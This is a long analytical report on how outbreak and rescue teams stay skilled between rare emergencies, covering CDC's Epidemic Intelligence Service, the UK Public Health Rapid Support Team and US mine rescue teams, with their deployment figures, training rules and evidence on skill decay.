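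A jump from five cases a week to fifteen could be an outbreak, or it could mean that a large clinic has started to report. An officer who has evaluated one surveillance system in detail will know to check the second possibility before alarming anyone. In 2022, after Hurricane Fiona hit Puerto Rico, the EIS officer Forrest Jones helped review the island's surveillance of leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people can catch from floodwater. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* includes his work among its examples.

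Surveillance has prompted many investigations. Thacker, Stroup and Sencer (2011) reviewed the Epi-Aids of 1946 to 2005 in *Epidemic Assistance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*. In 1966–1975, 273 of 1,077 (25%) began with a finding in surveillance data. In 1996–2005, 435 of 846 (51%) either began that way or used surveillance data in their analysis, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

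Evaluating a surveillance system is also easy to interrupt, since the data will still be there in a month, and it is worth doing even if no epidemic comes. It doesn't teach officers to go into a town where people are frightened and get them to talk, so they need field investigations too.

### How often officers leave their posts

The number of Epi-Aids rose from 136 in the first decade of records, 1946–1955, to 1,077 in 1966–1975, then fell gradually to 846 in 1996–2005. Thacker and colleagues think the levelling off reflects stronger state health departments and more complex investigations. They count 4,484 Epi-Aids and 2,815 officers over the sixty years, or about 1.6 Epi-Aids per officer. On average, officers took part in more than that, because several could join the same investigation.

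Coronado and colleagues counted 807 Epi-Aids between 2005 and 2014, on which 698 officers made 1,522 deployments, about 2.2 each. With some 80 recruits a year and a two-year term, CDC had around 160 officers in post, so the average officer went on roughly one Epi-Aid a year. Epi-Aids lasted one to three weeks each, so they took between 2% and 6% of the average officer's time.

Most field investigations are local and fall outside the Epi-Aid system. Officers and other CDC staff in the states and abroad carried out 600 to 800 of these a year. CDC's fact sheet *Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2025) gives a more recent total of more than 300 public health investigations a year. The table divides each figure by the number of officers in post.

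| Measure | Number a year | Officers in post | Per officer each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epi-Aid deployments, 2005–2014 | 152 | about 160 | about 1 |
| Other field investigations, same period | 600–800 | about 160 | 4 to 5 at most |
| All investigations, 2025 fact sheet | over 300 | 96–135 | 2 to 3 or more |

The middle row is an upper limit, since officers did not do all of that work alone. The bottom row may use a narrower definition, so we can't conclude from it that officers now investigate less. On any of these figures, an officer gets a few real investigations a year. That is fewer than the ten new domestic cases for each member of the NTSB's aviation staff, but enough that long gaps without one should be uncommon. The number varies by post.

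Few of these investigations make the news. A programme official told Federal News Network (2016) that most of the work was routine outbreak investigations inside the United States, such as infections in hospitals or Legionnaires' disease in New York. CDC's examples from fiscal 2025 include severe reactions to an injected antibiotic in Alabama, where some patients died, and guests' exposure to bats at a national park lodge in Wyoming. Such cases are routine work for the EIS, as light aircraft accidents are for the NTSB.

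The average also doesn't show the years when nearly all officers deploy. In 2005 CDC sent 98 officers to evacuation centres and areas affected by Hurricane Katrina. Only three Epi-Aids concerned Katrina, and no Epi-Aid that year had more than four officers, so at least 86 of the 98 must have deployed outside the Epi-Aid system. The Epi-Aid count therefore badly understates deployment in a disaster. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015, every officer worked on the response, in the United States or West Africa. Nearly all officers were also mobilised in 1955, to investigate a polio vaccine that contained live virus.

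Teams also grew, from an average of about one officer per Epi-Aid in 2005 to about four in 2014. Over the same years, the number of Epi-Aids fell from 78 to 62, but deployments roughly tripled to about 250. Counting only investigations would therefore have suggested that demand was falling.

### What fills the other weeks

*Examples of applied public health* (Carroll, Rashid and colleagues, 2017) covers the 35 officers who worked at CDC's environmental health centre and its sister agency for toxic substances between 2006 and 2015. They wrote 61 journal articles that met the review's criteria, nearly two each, and the two bodies led 110 Epi-Aids over about the same period. When their own officers were already in the field, officers from elsewhere in CDC took the next investigation. This is an inexpensive way to provide cover, and it works because all officers have the same basic training.

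Some of their work consisted of longer studies suited to quiet periods. Officers were among the first to draw attention to poisoning by electronic cigarettes. They reported that yearly calls about the devices rose from 238 in 2011 to 3,692 in 2014, and that more than half of the cases involved children under five. The analysis required no travel, and an officer could have set it aside for three weeks without harm. Others studied heat illness in athletes and lead in the blood of refugee children. After hurricanes and floods, officers used a standard household survey to find out quickly whether people lacked food, water or electricity.

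Much of the officers' writing comes from Epi-Aids. The team usually prepares its report to the authority within about a month. Of the 807 Epi-Aids that Coronado and colleagues studied, 394 led to at least one publication. Half of the brief reports in CDC's weekly bulletin appeared within 196 days of the start of the investigation, but the median journal article took 828 days, which is longer than the two-year fellowship. Officers were first authors on 86% of those articles, so many of them must have finished the work in their next job.

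Officers can interrupt their writing to respond to an emergency, but they may not finish it within a two-year term. Britain's outbreak team, which also combines response with research, has more time to complete its studies. To finish a study after their term ends, EIS officers depend on a supervisor who remembers why it mattered and a new employer who lets them work on it.

### Two years, then out

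Each July about half of the officers leave and a new class arrives, so the average officer has served for about a year and nobody has served for more than two. Unused skills have little time to fade, and training has little time to go out of date.

Newcomers also bring techniques that the agency lacks. Thacker and colleagues mention a statistician who introduced a new measure of socioeconomic status in the 1950s and an anthropologist who used anthropological methods to investigate polio in Arizona in 1956. They found that 65% of Epi-Aid reports from 1956–1965 contained no statistical results, while only 3% of those from 1996–2005 lacked statistical methods. They attribute the change partly to computers, statistical software and the introductory course. Epidemiology was changing too, so staff turnover doesn't explain the whole shift, but the fixed term made it easy for new methods to enter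 the agency.

The two-year term means CDC loses every officer just as she becomes useful. Continuity depends on supervisors, most of whom are former officers. CDC also posts permanent staff to health departments, and their duties include supervising EIS officers. CDC's *Career Epidemiology Field Officers* gives 56 as the planned size of that network. Supervisors know which state laboratory is slow, how the last outbreak of the same disease began and which explanation turned out to be wrong. As long as it keeps them, the programme can lose half its officers every year without much damage.

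The programme also trains people who go on to other public health jobs. By February 2026 it had 4,175 former officers, who held more than a third of state epidemiologist posts and 44% of state public health veterinarian posts. The first class started in 1951, so over a thousand former officers must have died or retired. If classes of 75 to 80 were typical of the last thirty years, perhaps 2,300 are still of working age.

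Graduates are a looser reserve than surge staff. Most already work in public health, many in the departments that an epidemic would hit, so they strengthen the first response but can't easily leave to help another state. Their field skills may have faded, particularly if they now manage budgets and staff. Fewer may also be staying in public health. CDC reported in 2023 and again in August 2025 that 97% of recent graduates continued in the field, then gave 90% in early 2026 and about 88% that August. The figures may cover different groups of graduates, and a bad year for public health hiring could explain part of any fall.

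It is harder to show that the fellowship makes people good at investigating outbreaks. An international network of field epidemiology programmes accredited the EIS in 2016 and again, with distinction in every standard, in 2023. *Seven years of the field epidemiology training programme (FETP) at Chennai*, an evaluation of a similar Indian programme, reports that most graduates rated themselves able to work unsupervised in all seven core skills by the end. Most said they had started with at most an awareness of six of the skills and no ability in the seventh, operational research. These are self-ratings, and graduates of a demanding course have reason to think it worked. A better test would be to give new and departing officers the same staged outbreak and compare how long they took to find the source.

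### Fewer officers and fewer supervisors

In February 2025, during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, managers told EIS officers that they would lose their jobs, then reversed the decision after an uproar, according to Meador in *Q&A*. CDC reportedly dismissed 1,400 other employees. After reports that the cuts had at least halved the number of officers, CDC said that all the officers remained in post, according to Healio's *CDC disease detectives remain in their positions, agency says* (2025).

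A federal hiring freeze then threatened the incoming class. Since one class leaves every summer, a single missed intake would have halved the programme without any dismissals. CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* reports that the health department exempted the officers. Any team with a short fixed term has this weakness, since it would lose half its people in a year-long freeze that a permanent agency could withstand.

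The programme had in fact begun to shrink before 2025:

| Class starting in July | Applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 306 | 86 |
| 2024 | 316 | 50 |
| 2025 | 340 | 47 |
| 2026 | 274 | 40 |

The programme had 172 officers in 2023. CDC (2024) counted 135 in July 2024, six months before the change of administration, and there were 95 by early 2026. If all 40 recruits of 2026 took up their places, the programme now has at most 87 officers, about half the 2023 number.

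The programme probably still has enough officers for ordinary demand. If CDC still had to fill 152 Epi-Aid deployments a year, as in 2005–2014, each officer would deploy nearly twice a year and be away for at most six weeks. Demand may now be lower. CDC numbers its Epi-Aids by year, and the highest number among its examples from fiscal 2025 is eleven. The true total could be higher, but the quietest year between 2005 and 2014 had 62. The loss of officers would matter in a disaster, because 98 deployed after Katrina, more than the whole programme has today.

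Supervisors may be the scarcer group. CDC has cut its staff by about 27% since fiscal 2024 (Federal News Network, *CDC’s Ebola fight contends with staffing cuts and low employee morale*, 2026). Dismissals in October 2025 removed the directors' offices of the centres for respiratory diseases and global health (IBTimes UK, *RFK Jr.'s CDC Turns to Unpaid Airport Volunteers for Ebola Screening*, 2026), which hosted 19 of the 95 officers. The effect on officers is uncertain because the health department reversed many of the 2025 layoffs and a director's office seldom supervises trainees from day to day.

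The 2026 Ebola outbreak has tested the agency with these reduced numbers. In May its managers asked staff to volunteer for the response, including screening passengers at American airports. The centre that plays a major part in the response also hosted 19 other officers. In a survey there, half of the 340 respondents described their morale as somewhat or very low. Nearly 40% of the written answers mentioned staffing and budgets, though about 90% of respondents were proud of the work.

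CDC has been slow to replace the staff it lost. By a staff union's count, it made 95 new hires between January and July 2026, about one for every six people it had laid off or put on leave (The Pulse of NH, *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*, 2026). In October the agency's leaders told staff that a hiring plan was nearly finished, but employees had heard much the same since March (Heckman, *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*, 2026). The EIS took applications for its class of 2027 between March and June 2026. CDC can train a new officer in two years, but replacing a supervisor who has worked through several epidemics takes much longer.

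## The UK Public Health Rapid Support Team: research and training between outbreaks

The UK Public Health Rapid Support Team (UK-PHRST) sends specialists to outbreaks in low- and middle-income countries. The government announced it in 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, and launched it in November 2016 with £20 million of aid money for five years. Unlike EIS officers, who do a host department's ordinary work between outbreaks, UK-PHRST's members have no host department, so its founders had to decide what they would do between deployments. UK-PHRST's *Four-year strategic framework* (2018) sets out three tasks: respond to outbreaks, do research that improves the response, and help other countries build their own ability to respond. Research and training are the team's steady workload.

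The epidemic had shown why an outbreak team might need researchers. During it, the death rate among Ebola patients fell from 70 or 80% to about 50%. Someone involved in conceiving the team told Raftery, Hossain and Palmer (2021), for *An innovative and integrated model for global outbreak response and research*, that nobody knows why, because responders did not collect enough data. Most trials of treatments and tests started too late to enrol enough patients to give an answer. Britain's chief medical officer therefore wanted a team that could begin a study in the first days of an outbreak, which requires people who have prepared one beforehand.

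### Two employers for one team

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the government body that replaced Public Health England, runs the team jointly with the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), a university. UKHSA has the main responsibility for responding to outbreaks and LSHTM for research, but the 2018 framework expected every deployable member to do all three of the team's tasks and gave them posts at both organisations.

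| Task | Main responsibility | Between outbreaks | During an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | UKHSA | Watch for new outbreaks; train | Deploy, usually for four to six weeks |
| Research | LSHTM | Run longer studies; draft study plans for future outbreaks | Start urgent studies if the country agrees |
| Training others | Both | Courses, workshops and exercises abroad | Coach local staff on the job |

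The government paid the two partners separately. The agency received its share through the health department, while the school held a research grant overseen by the National Institute for Health Research. Managers had to report to two bodies with different interests and then combine the reports. Some people at the agency told Raftery and colleagues it would have been simpler to give the agency all the money and let it hire the school. A senior manager defended the split, arguing that a partner that controls all the money also has all the power. But some respondents thought dividing the responsibilities also separated research from the outbreak response it was meant to improve.

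### Eleven people ready to leave

In 2018 the deployable team had a director and eleven specialists: three epidemiologists, two microbiologists, a doctor and a nurse who could treat patients and run clinical research, an infection control nurse, a social scientist, a data scientist and a logistician. They had to be ready to leave within 48 hours of ministers' approval, which could only follow a formal request from the affected country or an international body.

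Team members can leave quickly because they have no other job. The team's director, Ed Newman, lists staff with "no 'day job'" first among the lessons in his slides, *UK Government’s Public Health Support team for Public Health Emergencies*. Foreign experts usually come through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which the World Health Organization (WHO) uses to ask institutions to lend staff. Those institutions must find somebody to cover each post before its holder can go.

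Before deploying, members take two online security courses and an induction workshop. They then spend three days practising how to stay safe in dangerous places, including in a simulated terrorist attack, and another day learning about gunfire, bombs and protective equipment. A four-day simulated deployment adds language difficulties and friction within the team. Hardly any of this training covers epidemiology or laboratory work, so members depend on deployments, research and teaching to keep those skills in use.

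Deployments take up a modest share of the core team's time. UK-PHRST's *Three-year strategic framework*, published in 2022, reports 26 outbreak responses between April 2017 and April 2022, involving 80 staff and 522 person-weeks in the field. The eleven core members have 2,860 working weeks in five years, before subtracting holidays, so fieldwork would have taken about 18% of their time if they had done all of it. The true share is lower because reservists and trainees also went. The 18% excludes preparation, recovery and the remote support that members gave during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is still well above the 2% to 6% of an EIS officer's time that Epi-Aids took.

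Averages don't show how unevenly the work falls on such a small team. The team made ten deployments to the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) during the Ebola epidemic of 2018–2019, and had people there throughout 2019. When both microbiologists are abroad, nobody in the core team can do the laboratory part of a study in London.

### A reserve too large to practise on real outbreaks

The 2018 plan was to recruit five to ten reservists for each of seven kinds of post, or 35 to 70 people in total. They would have the same training as the core team, and each would deploy at least once every two years to stay skilled and interested.

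There were too few outbreaks to keep the planned reserve in practice through deployments alone. A pool of that size needs between 18 and 35 trips a year. All the fieldwork of UK-PHRST's first five years, including the core team's, amounts to about 21 trips a year at five weeks a trip. Even the smallest planned reserve would have taken most of these and left few for the full-time specialists. Reservists therefore have to get some of their practice from other work, and UK-PHRST's 2022 plan was to use them in training and some research as well as deployments.

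Reservists work elsewhere in public health. While they are abroad, the team pays them under a separate contract, so their own department saves the salary and can hire cover. The arrangement didn't help during the pandemic, when those departments needed their own experts and few reservists could leave. The team also draws on trainees from Britain's field epidemiology programme, a counterpart to the EIS. The 2022 plan offered places to five or six trainees a year and encouraged them to join the reserve after graduating.

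### When the researchers have to leave

The 2018 framework gives outbreak response priority when it conflicts with research. To keep studies going, it calls for more than one person able to do each essential task, and for written continuity plans that say which university staff will take over while team members are away. Nobody had yet drafted the continuity plans when Raftery and colleagues did their interviews in 2017 and 2018.

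The funding rules made it harder for projects to recover from interruptions. The government had to spend its aid money within the year, so most projects lasted only six to twelve months, including the time needed to set up the study and arrange staff contracts. A six-week deployment takes up almost a quarter of a six-month project and about an eighth of a twelve-month one. A researcher with flexible funding could finish six weeks late, but the team's researchers might have no money left by then. Each proposal had to pass an academic committee, the team's managers and NIHR, which checked that it was a proper use of aid.

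Research and response also competed for money. The research budget was about £500,000 a year but could change with the cost of outbreaks. Managers set aside around 85% for longer-term research and 15%, or £75,000, for studies during or just after an outbreak. The team commissioned 40 projects in its first five years, according to UKHSA's *Five years of the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team* (2021). If the budget stayed at £500,000, each project would have received roughly £60,000 on average, which would not pay for many people to cover for an absent colleague.

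During the plague outbreak in Madagascar in late 2017, the team sent two epidemiologists and a clinician, who noticed that doctors struggled to tell pneumonic plague from other chest infections. They worked with local partners to design a study of patients' symptoms. Because they had to start from nothing, they needed two weeks to get ready, even though the emergency fund approved the study quickly. By then the outbreak was winding down, and they struggled to recruit enough patients.

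Two weeks is fast for clinical research, so any further delay has to be removed before the outbreak starts. UK-PHRST's approach in 2018 was to identify the questions that only an outbreak can answer, write detailed study plans for them, and submit these to ethics committees in Britain and in the countries at risk. Responders would then only have to adapt a plan to the place and the disease. Writing plans can be interrupted, so it suits quiet periods better than a field study that requires weekly patient visits. It also makes the next deployment more useful.

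A prepared study still needs permission. Newman estimates that 70% of deployments go through international bodies, 20% through direct agreements with governments and 10% with Britain's emergency medical team. Team members told Raftery and colleagues that research was easier to set up when a government invited them directly. WHO sets the initial terms of GOARN deployments, so the team has less say over whether it can do research during its most common kind of deployment.

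### What the two evaluations found

Raftery and colleagues based their case study on 19 interviews, the team's documents and meetings they attended. Fifteen of the interviewees had helped conceive, manage, staff or advise the team, and only four were outside stakeholders, including the health department that funded it, so the study is mainly an account by insiders of the first two years. They valued being able to leave other work and deploy immediately, and having a reserve of research money that let them start a study without a long application. They also thought the university partnership gave the team expertise and overseas contacts that a ministry would have lacked.

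Training others was the least developed of the three tasks. The original plan was to open regional centres, starting in Sierra Leone, where members would spend much of their time on research and teaching. Members feared that splitting about nine people across three places would break up the team, and the managers later abandoned the plan. Raftery and colleagues suggest that the strain of doing all three tasks may have influenced that decision.

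The *UK-PHRST end-point evaluation (final report)* (2021), by Itad, a consultancy the team hired, covered the whole period since the team's launch. It drew on 74 interviews with the team and the people it worked with. Itad found that the team had achieved or exceeded most of its planned outputs, or was making good progress towards them. GOARN and the governments that received help reported that responses were faster and more effective when the team deployed.

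Itad also found that the team had too few people for its work. Staff had left, short-term funding made it hard to replace them, and reservists were difficult to obtain, so the team could not fully meet demand without a high risk of burnout. Itad gathered its evidence in autumn 2020, during the pandemic, and might have found less strain in an ordinary year. But the hiring problem had a cause unrelated to COVID-19. DHSC's *MoU Amendment 3 (2017) for UK PHRST*, an agreement between the health department and the agency, records that they extended the project in January 2021 only until that September, and in August 2021 only until the following March, so a recruit could count on about eight months' work.

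Meanwhile the team consistently spent less than it had planned. Itad took this as a sign of efficiency, since the team still produced its outputs. It could equally mean that the team had money for staff it could not hire, which would fit the evidence of overwork. A larger budget would not have solved that problem without a longer commitment.

The research had the weakest results. Itad found little to no evidence that anyone had applied the findings to an outbreak response or to policy, with one exception, and the team had no strategy for getting them used. Itad recommended choosing questions that better matched responders' needs. Neither evaluation tested members' skills, so it is unknown whether doing the research helped them handle outbreaks better.

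### Quiet-period work that reached a later outbreak

The exception Itad found was research on protective equipment for Lassa fever, a viral disease that rodents spread in West Africa and that can also pass between people in hospitals. The findings influenced the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control's guidelines on preventing infection with such viruses. Nigeria has Lassa outbreaks most dry seasons, so staff would soon have had reason to use the guidelines, but the research's influence on them does not show that nurses changed what they wore.

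A more recent project began in January 2024, when researchers in Uganda and Britain started testing a package of mental health support for use in epidemics. Newman reports that they redirected the project towards preparing Uganda for mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, but he gives no results.

Training is the clearest documented example of the team's work between outbreaks. In February 2024 Ghana's health ministry, WHO and the team ran a three-day exercise on how communities would notice and report a health threat. The 65 participants came from three communities in two districts, together with officials responsible for health, disasters, animals and the environment. They examined what their communities could already do and what was missing. WHO and the team used the lessons to write a course that teaches community health workers and volunteers how to spot cases, care for people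 at home and talk to frightened neighbours. They also wrote a version for training trainers.

The trainers' version was in use within a year. According to LSHTM's *UK Public Health Rapid Support Team (UK-PHRST)*, the team and WHO delivered it in the DRC in January 2025, during an mpox outbreak, and in Uganda that February, during an Ebola outbreak. It suited both outbreaks because trainers can adapt the material to different diseases. LSHTM, which is one of the team's two partners, does not report whether the training slowed either outbreak. The case still suggests that an exercise is more useful when someone turns its lessons into material that responders can use.

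The team's microbiologists have also rehearsed with their own equipment, taking their mobile laboratory on a mock deployment in Turkey and Georgia as part of an exercise for WHO's network of such laboratories. In 2026 the team sent the laboratory to St Helena, a remote British territory in the South Atlantic, with two microbiologists and an infection control specialist. They went to test for hantavirus, a dangerous virus that rodents carry, and to help the island's hospital prepare for cases.

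### The 2026 renewal

In June 2026 the government renewed the research partnership for five years with £18 million, again led by LSHTM. That is £3.6 million a year, about seven times the 2018 research budget, although the new sum may cover salaries and partners' costs that the old figure left out. The five-year term may matter as much as the amount, because annual budgets hampered the early projects.

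The team had already begun taking on fewer and apparently longer projects. It had completed or started 42 by spring 2022 and 52 by October 2025, so its rate fell from around eight new projects a year to about three. One of them was a three-year trial in Brazil and Cabo Verde of a warning system that relies on community leaders.

The renewal also changes who leads the research. LSHTM's British partners are the University of Oxford and the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, and its overseas partners are institutions in Bangladesh, Uganda, the DRC and Somalia and an African inter-state veterinary school, with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention coordinating. The overseas partners will help choose the questions and lead the studies, which cover subjects from diagnostic tests and mental health to AI tools for detecting epidemics. LSHTM presents this as a matter of fairness,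 but it should also help with continuity, because a study led from Kampala need not stop when a British colleague leaves for an outbreak elsewhere. This helps less when the outbreak is in the partner's own country.

On the day of the announcement, the team was deploying seven specialists in response to an Ebola outbreak in the DRC. Four were going to the east of the country, where one of the new partners, a university, is based. One was going to the capital and one to the neighbouring Republic of Congo, while a modeller worked remotely. In 2022, UK-PHRST planned to expand its core team from 11 to 17. If the team reached that size and all six travellers came from it, the deployment sent about a third of it abroad.

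LSHTM's September 2026 update lists 18 training activities in the first quarter of the year's programme, which included work in April to map how cholera reports travel through Somalia's health system. Most of that work probably came before the Ebola deployment, which began only in June. The research partners first met in July and still had proposals to finalise.

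## Mine rescue teams: required practice where real emergencies are rare

American mine rescuers usually work as miners, unlike UK-PHRST's specialists, who can leave at short notice because they have no other job. After an underground fire, explosion or flood, they put on breathing apparatus and go in to search for survivors, fight fires and restore the flow of air. They don't have a steady supply of smaller cases to learn from, as NTSB investigators do, and a miner may spend years on a team without a real rescue. Drills and contests provide nearly all of their practice, and federal regulations set the minimum amount.

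### What the regulations require

In 1980 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates American mines, issued its first rules for rescue teams under the current mine safety law. In January 2006 an explosion at the Sago coal mine in West Virginia killed twelve miners. After that and other coal mine disasters the same year, Congress passed the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response (MINER) Act, as MSHA recounts in the stricter rules it published for coal mines in 2008.

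An operator must have two teams available whenever anyone is underground in a coal mine. Each team has five members and an alternate, and its rescue station must be within an hour's drive of the mine. Members generally need at least one year of underground work in the past five years. The table gives the minimum practice that *Mine Rescue Teams* (1980), in the Code of Federal Regulations, required of each member as of August 2026. Teams at metal and other non-coal mines follow older, less demanding rules.

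| Practice | Coal teams | Other underground mines |
|---|---|---|
| First course on the breathing apparatus | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Refresher training | 96 hours a year | 40 hours a year |
| Longest permitted spacing | 8 hours every two months | 4 hours a month, or 8 every two months |
| Wearing the apparatus under oxygen | 2 hours every two months | 2 hours every two months |
| Training underground | Every six months | Every six months |
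| Wearing the apparatus in smoke, real or simulated | Once a year | Not required |
| Rescue contests | Two a year | Not required |

A coal team that trains for eight hours every two months completes only 48 of the 96 hours required each year, which leaves 48 for contests, visits to the mines it covers and extra drills. Anyone who misses more than eight hours in a year can't serve until they make up the time.

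This is a cheap way for the employer to maintain a response team. Twelve people training for 96 hours each use 1,152 hours a year, or about seven months of one full-time job, not counting the cost of trainers, equipment and travel. Members count as available while they are at their ordinary work or off duty, and their ordinary work is easy to interrupt because a serious fire would stop production anyway.

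Mining coal doesn't exercise rescue skills, but it keeps rescuers' knowledge of the mine up to date as tunnels advance and managers reroute the air. A team whose members work at the mine needs to train there only once a year if the mine is large (more than 36 underground employees) and twice if it is small. A contract team, which comes from another mine or an outside company, must train at each large mine every three months. These extra visits partly make up for the daily exposure that outsiders lack. State employees on rescue teams who inspect mines or train rescuers for a living may count that work as no more than half of their training.

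The rules may be out of date. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory health and safety training* requires MSHA to update its criteria for certifying teams every five years, but the regulations for coal teams list no amendment since June 2009. MSHA may have reviewed them and seen no reason to change them.

### A rescue contest, step by step

To count towards the two contests required each year, a contest must have a winner, at least three teams wearing their oxygen apparatus, and trained judges who watch and time each team and give written feedback. The feedback is important, given the Ugandan evidence that frequent practice alone doesn't protect a skill.

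The procedure below comes from MSHA's *Coal Mine Rescue Rules* (2026), which a mine rescue association drafts and the agency accepts. A team brings seven to ten people. Five explore, one stays behind as briefing officer, and one plays the patient. Any others can handle the communication line or staff a command centre.

1. Guards keep the team in isolation, without phones or radios, until its turn, so that nobody learns the problem in advance.
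2. At the fresh air base, the point from which the explorers set out, the team has four minutes to arrange its equipment.
3. The captain starts the clock, and officials hand over a written problem and blank maps. Reading the problem, checking the apparatus and putting it on all use up working time.
4. The five explorers move through the mock mine in a prescribed order. They test the air and the roof, and placards stand in for hazards such as gas.
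5. They report by radio or telephone to the briefing officer, who draws a second map. The two sides may not compare maps side by side once exploration begins.
6. To reach missing miners, the team may have to redirect the air, pump out water or prop up the roof.
7. The team hands in its maps, and can later inspect its scorecards and prepare a written protest within 20 minutes.

The mock mine at a mine rescue contest is usually on a practice field or in a gymnasium (Jansky, Alexander and colleagues, *Mine Emergency Response Development/Mine Rescue Contest*, National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health). At a 2012 contest in Virginia, each of the 17 teams had 80 minutes (ISHN, *Mine rescue teams compete in Virginia*, 2012).

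Judges score the solution, the time taken, the maps and a written test by deducting points. A team loses two points for each map it fails to label and, on MSHA's *National Mine Rescue Contest Judges' Discount Card* (2026), five each time it departs from the written instructions. The written test has ten statements copied word for word from the contest rules with words missing, and six members have 15 minutes to fill them in together, so it mainly tests whether they have memorised the rulebook. If teams tie on points, their actual working time is only the fifth tie-breaker, which gives careful teams an advantage over fast ones.

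### How a real emergency differs

According to the contest rules, their gas limits and travel distances are for contests only, and teams should use discretion in a real emergency. Some of the other rules would also be hard to justify in a real emergency. Jansky and colleagues point out that a real team would almost certainly go straight to a fallen miner if it saw no hazard in the way. A contest team might first have to finish searching in the prescribed order, or stop for the check that the rules require at least every 20 minutes.

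Contest teams also work from better information than real ones. The rules guarantee that every solid line on the map is accurate and that the mine has no hidden openings, but in a real mine an explosion can wreck the walls that steer the air and leave the map wrong. However, contest teams can't help each other. Officials disqualify a team that learns about the problem early, whereas real teams work in succession and rely on what the previous team found.

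Contests differ most from real emergencies in who makes the decisions. In a contest, the five explorers and their briefing officer choose every move. In a real emergency, the mine operator drafts a plan, MSHA approves it, and a command centre directs the teams, so the underground teams cannot practise this process on their own.

In April 2008 NIOSH and Pennsylvania's mine safety bureau tried to combine the two kinds of exercise in a research coal mine near Pittsburgh. Eight teams that had never competed in an officially sanctioned contest took part over three days, each on one day only. Two or three teams worked on the same emergency in succession. When there were three, the first followed the smoke and carbon monoxide and moved the fresh air base into the mine, the second found and put out the fire, and the third brought out the missing miners. Judges scored the teams under national contest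 rules while a command centre of company, union, state and federal staff gave the orders.

Six of the eight teams disliked the combination. They thought the command centre wasted their time and sent them back over ground they had covered. The command staff struggled to keep track of where the teams were and thought they were slow. The staff had never trained together, and half of them admitted knowing little about the contest rules. The exercise was unfair as a contest, since the teams faced different tasks, but it was more useful as a rehearsal than their complaints suggest because it exposed a weakness that a gymnasium contest can't show. Two further exercises in 2009 put team members in the command centre as well as in the mine, so that they could see why decisions took so long.

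Before the MINER Act of 2006, according to Jansky and colleagues, the industry had "competition teams", which spent much of their training on contest rules, and "go teams", which seldom competed but answered emergencies. Since then, every coal team has had to compete, so go teams must spend some of their 96 training hours on contest rules that they would set aside in a fire.

It is not known whether success in contests leads to better rescues. An MSHA spokeswoman told Mining Monthly that teams with more experience of real situations do better in competitions, but that would show only that real rescues prepare teams for contests. None of the studies of mine rescue training described here followed teams from contests into real emergencies. Such a study would be difficult because there are few rescues to compare and their outcomes depend heavily on how bad the fire or explosion was.

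### How quickly miners forgot their breathing apparatus

Researchers have closely measured one relevant skill, putting on breathing apparatus, but mostly in ordinary miners rather than rescuers. Since 1981, American miners have had self-contained self-rescuers, portable oxygen sets for escaping through smoke. *An Overview of Research on Self-Contained Self-Rescuer Training* (Vaught, Brnich and colleagues, 1993) describes five years of studies by the University of Kentucky and the US Bureau of Mines, then the government's mining research agency.

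Rescue teams had faced the same problem decades earlier. Several rescuers died wearing early oxygen apparatus, often after only a few spoken instructions. In 1921 the industry adopted standards that included about 20 hours of initial training, nine of them wearing the apparatus, and the Bureau recommended further practice at least every six months. From October 1940 to July 1959, no wearer of approved apparatus is known to have died in an American coal mine. Better equipment and the selection of fit volunteers probably helped too, so it isn't clear how much the practice contributed.

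Ordinary miners got far less training than rescue teams. Their yearly refresher lasted eight hours and covered about a dozen subjects, and many saw only a film or a demonstration of the self-rescuer. In an early test, only 22 of 36 miners with this training completed the minimum steps needed to isolate their lungs from the surrounding air. The researchers then simplified the procedure. The miner kneels, puts the device on the floor and loops its strap over the neck. The three critical steps are to start the oxygen, insert the mouthpiece and put on the nose clip. Goggles, straps and hat come last.

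In 1986 the researchers taught this method to 155 of the Bureau's employees, each of whom practised until they got the whole sequence right. About 90 days later, the researchers retested 72 of them. Only 13 repeated their perfect performance, and another 12 did well enough to escape.

| People tested | Time since training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Bureau employees | About 90 days | 18% perfect; another 17% fit to escape |
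| 77 miners using a newer device | About 90 days | About 10% proficient |
| 243 miners at eight eastern mines | Up to a year | 10% to 63% proficient, depending on the mine |
| 31 miners at a western mine | 3 to 5 days | 74% perfect |

The first result depends on where the pass mark is set. Vaught, Brnich and Kellner report in *Effect of Training Strategy on Self-Contained Self-Rescuer Donning Performance* that 58 of the 72 still completed the three critical steps, though their average time rose from 15 seconds to 24. Most of the failures came later, with the goggles and straps, and the people who failed there could breathe safely but might not have been able to travel through smoke.

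Half of the 72 people had received a short refresher a month before the test, but it made almost no difference. Eight of the 36 who had the refresher performed perfectly, compared with five of the others, and seven in each group failed to isolate their lungs. The refresher was a shortened computer lesson, a paper exercise or a live demonstration, depending on how the person had first learned, so nobody handled the device during it.

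At the western mine, all 88 employees practised until they had made five perfect attempts in a row, which took an average of 25 minutes each. Most still performed well within a week, but at 90 days their skill had fallen about as sharply as that of the Bureau's employees, despite the extra repetition on the first day. The mine's safety staff then added practice to fire drills and escape-route walks, and proficiency stayed similar to that of the best eastern mine, where miners had trained only a week before their test. The comparison wasn't controlled, and a company that takes on extra drills may be more careful in other ways, but it suggests that adding a few minutes of practice to an existing routine can maintain a skill that a yearly class can't.

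The newer device gave the worst result, although its users had also practised until perfect. The researchers suspected that training on the old device was interfering with use of the new one, and tested 41 workers who had trained on the old model every year. Workers who had just practised with the old model and then put on the new one made more mistakes than a comparison group that put on the old one after a year without practice. The groups were small, and the new device may simply have been harder to use. But a team that changes its equipment can't assume skills from earlier drills will carry over.

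The two-month interval for rescue teams is shorter than the 90 days after which most of these people failed, but none of the studies tested anyone at 60 days. Rescuers also have an advantage over escaping miners, because they put on their apparatus in clean air and others can check it before they go in. But in the CPR trial, only monthly practice brought most people up to the standard, so two months may be too long for a skill that offers no such chance to catch mistakes.

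### What drills preserve and what they miss

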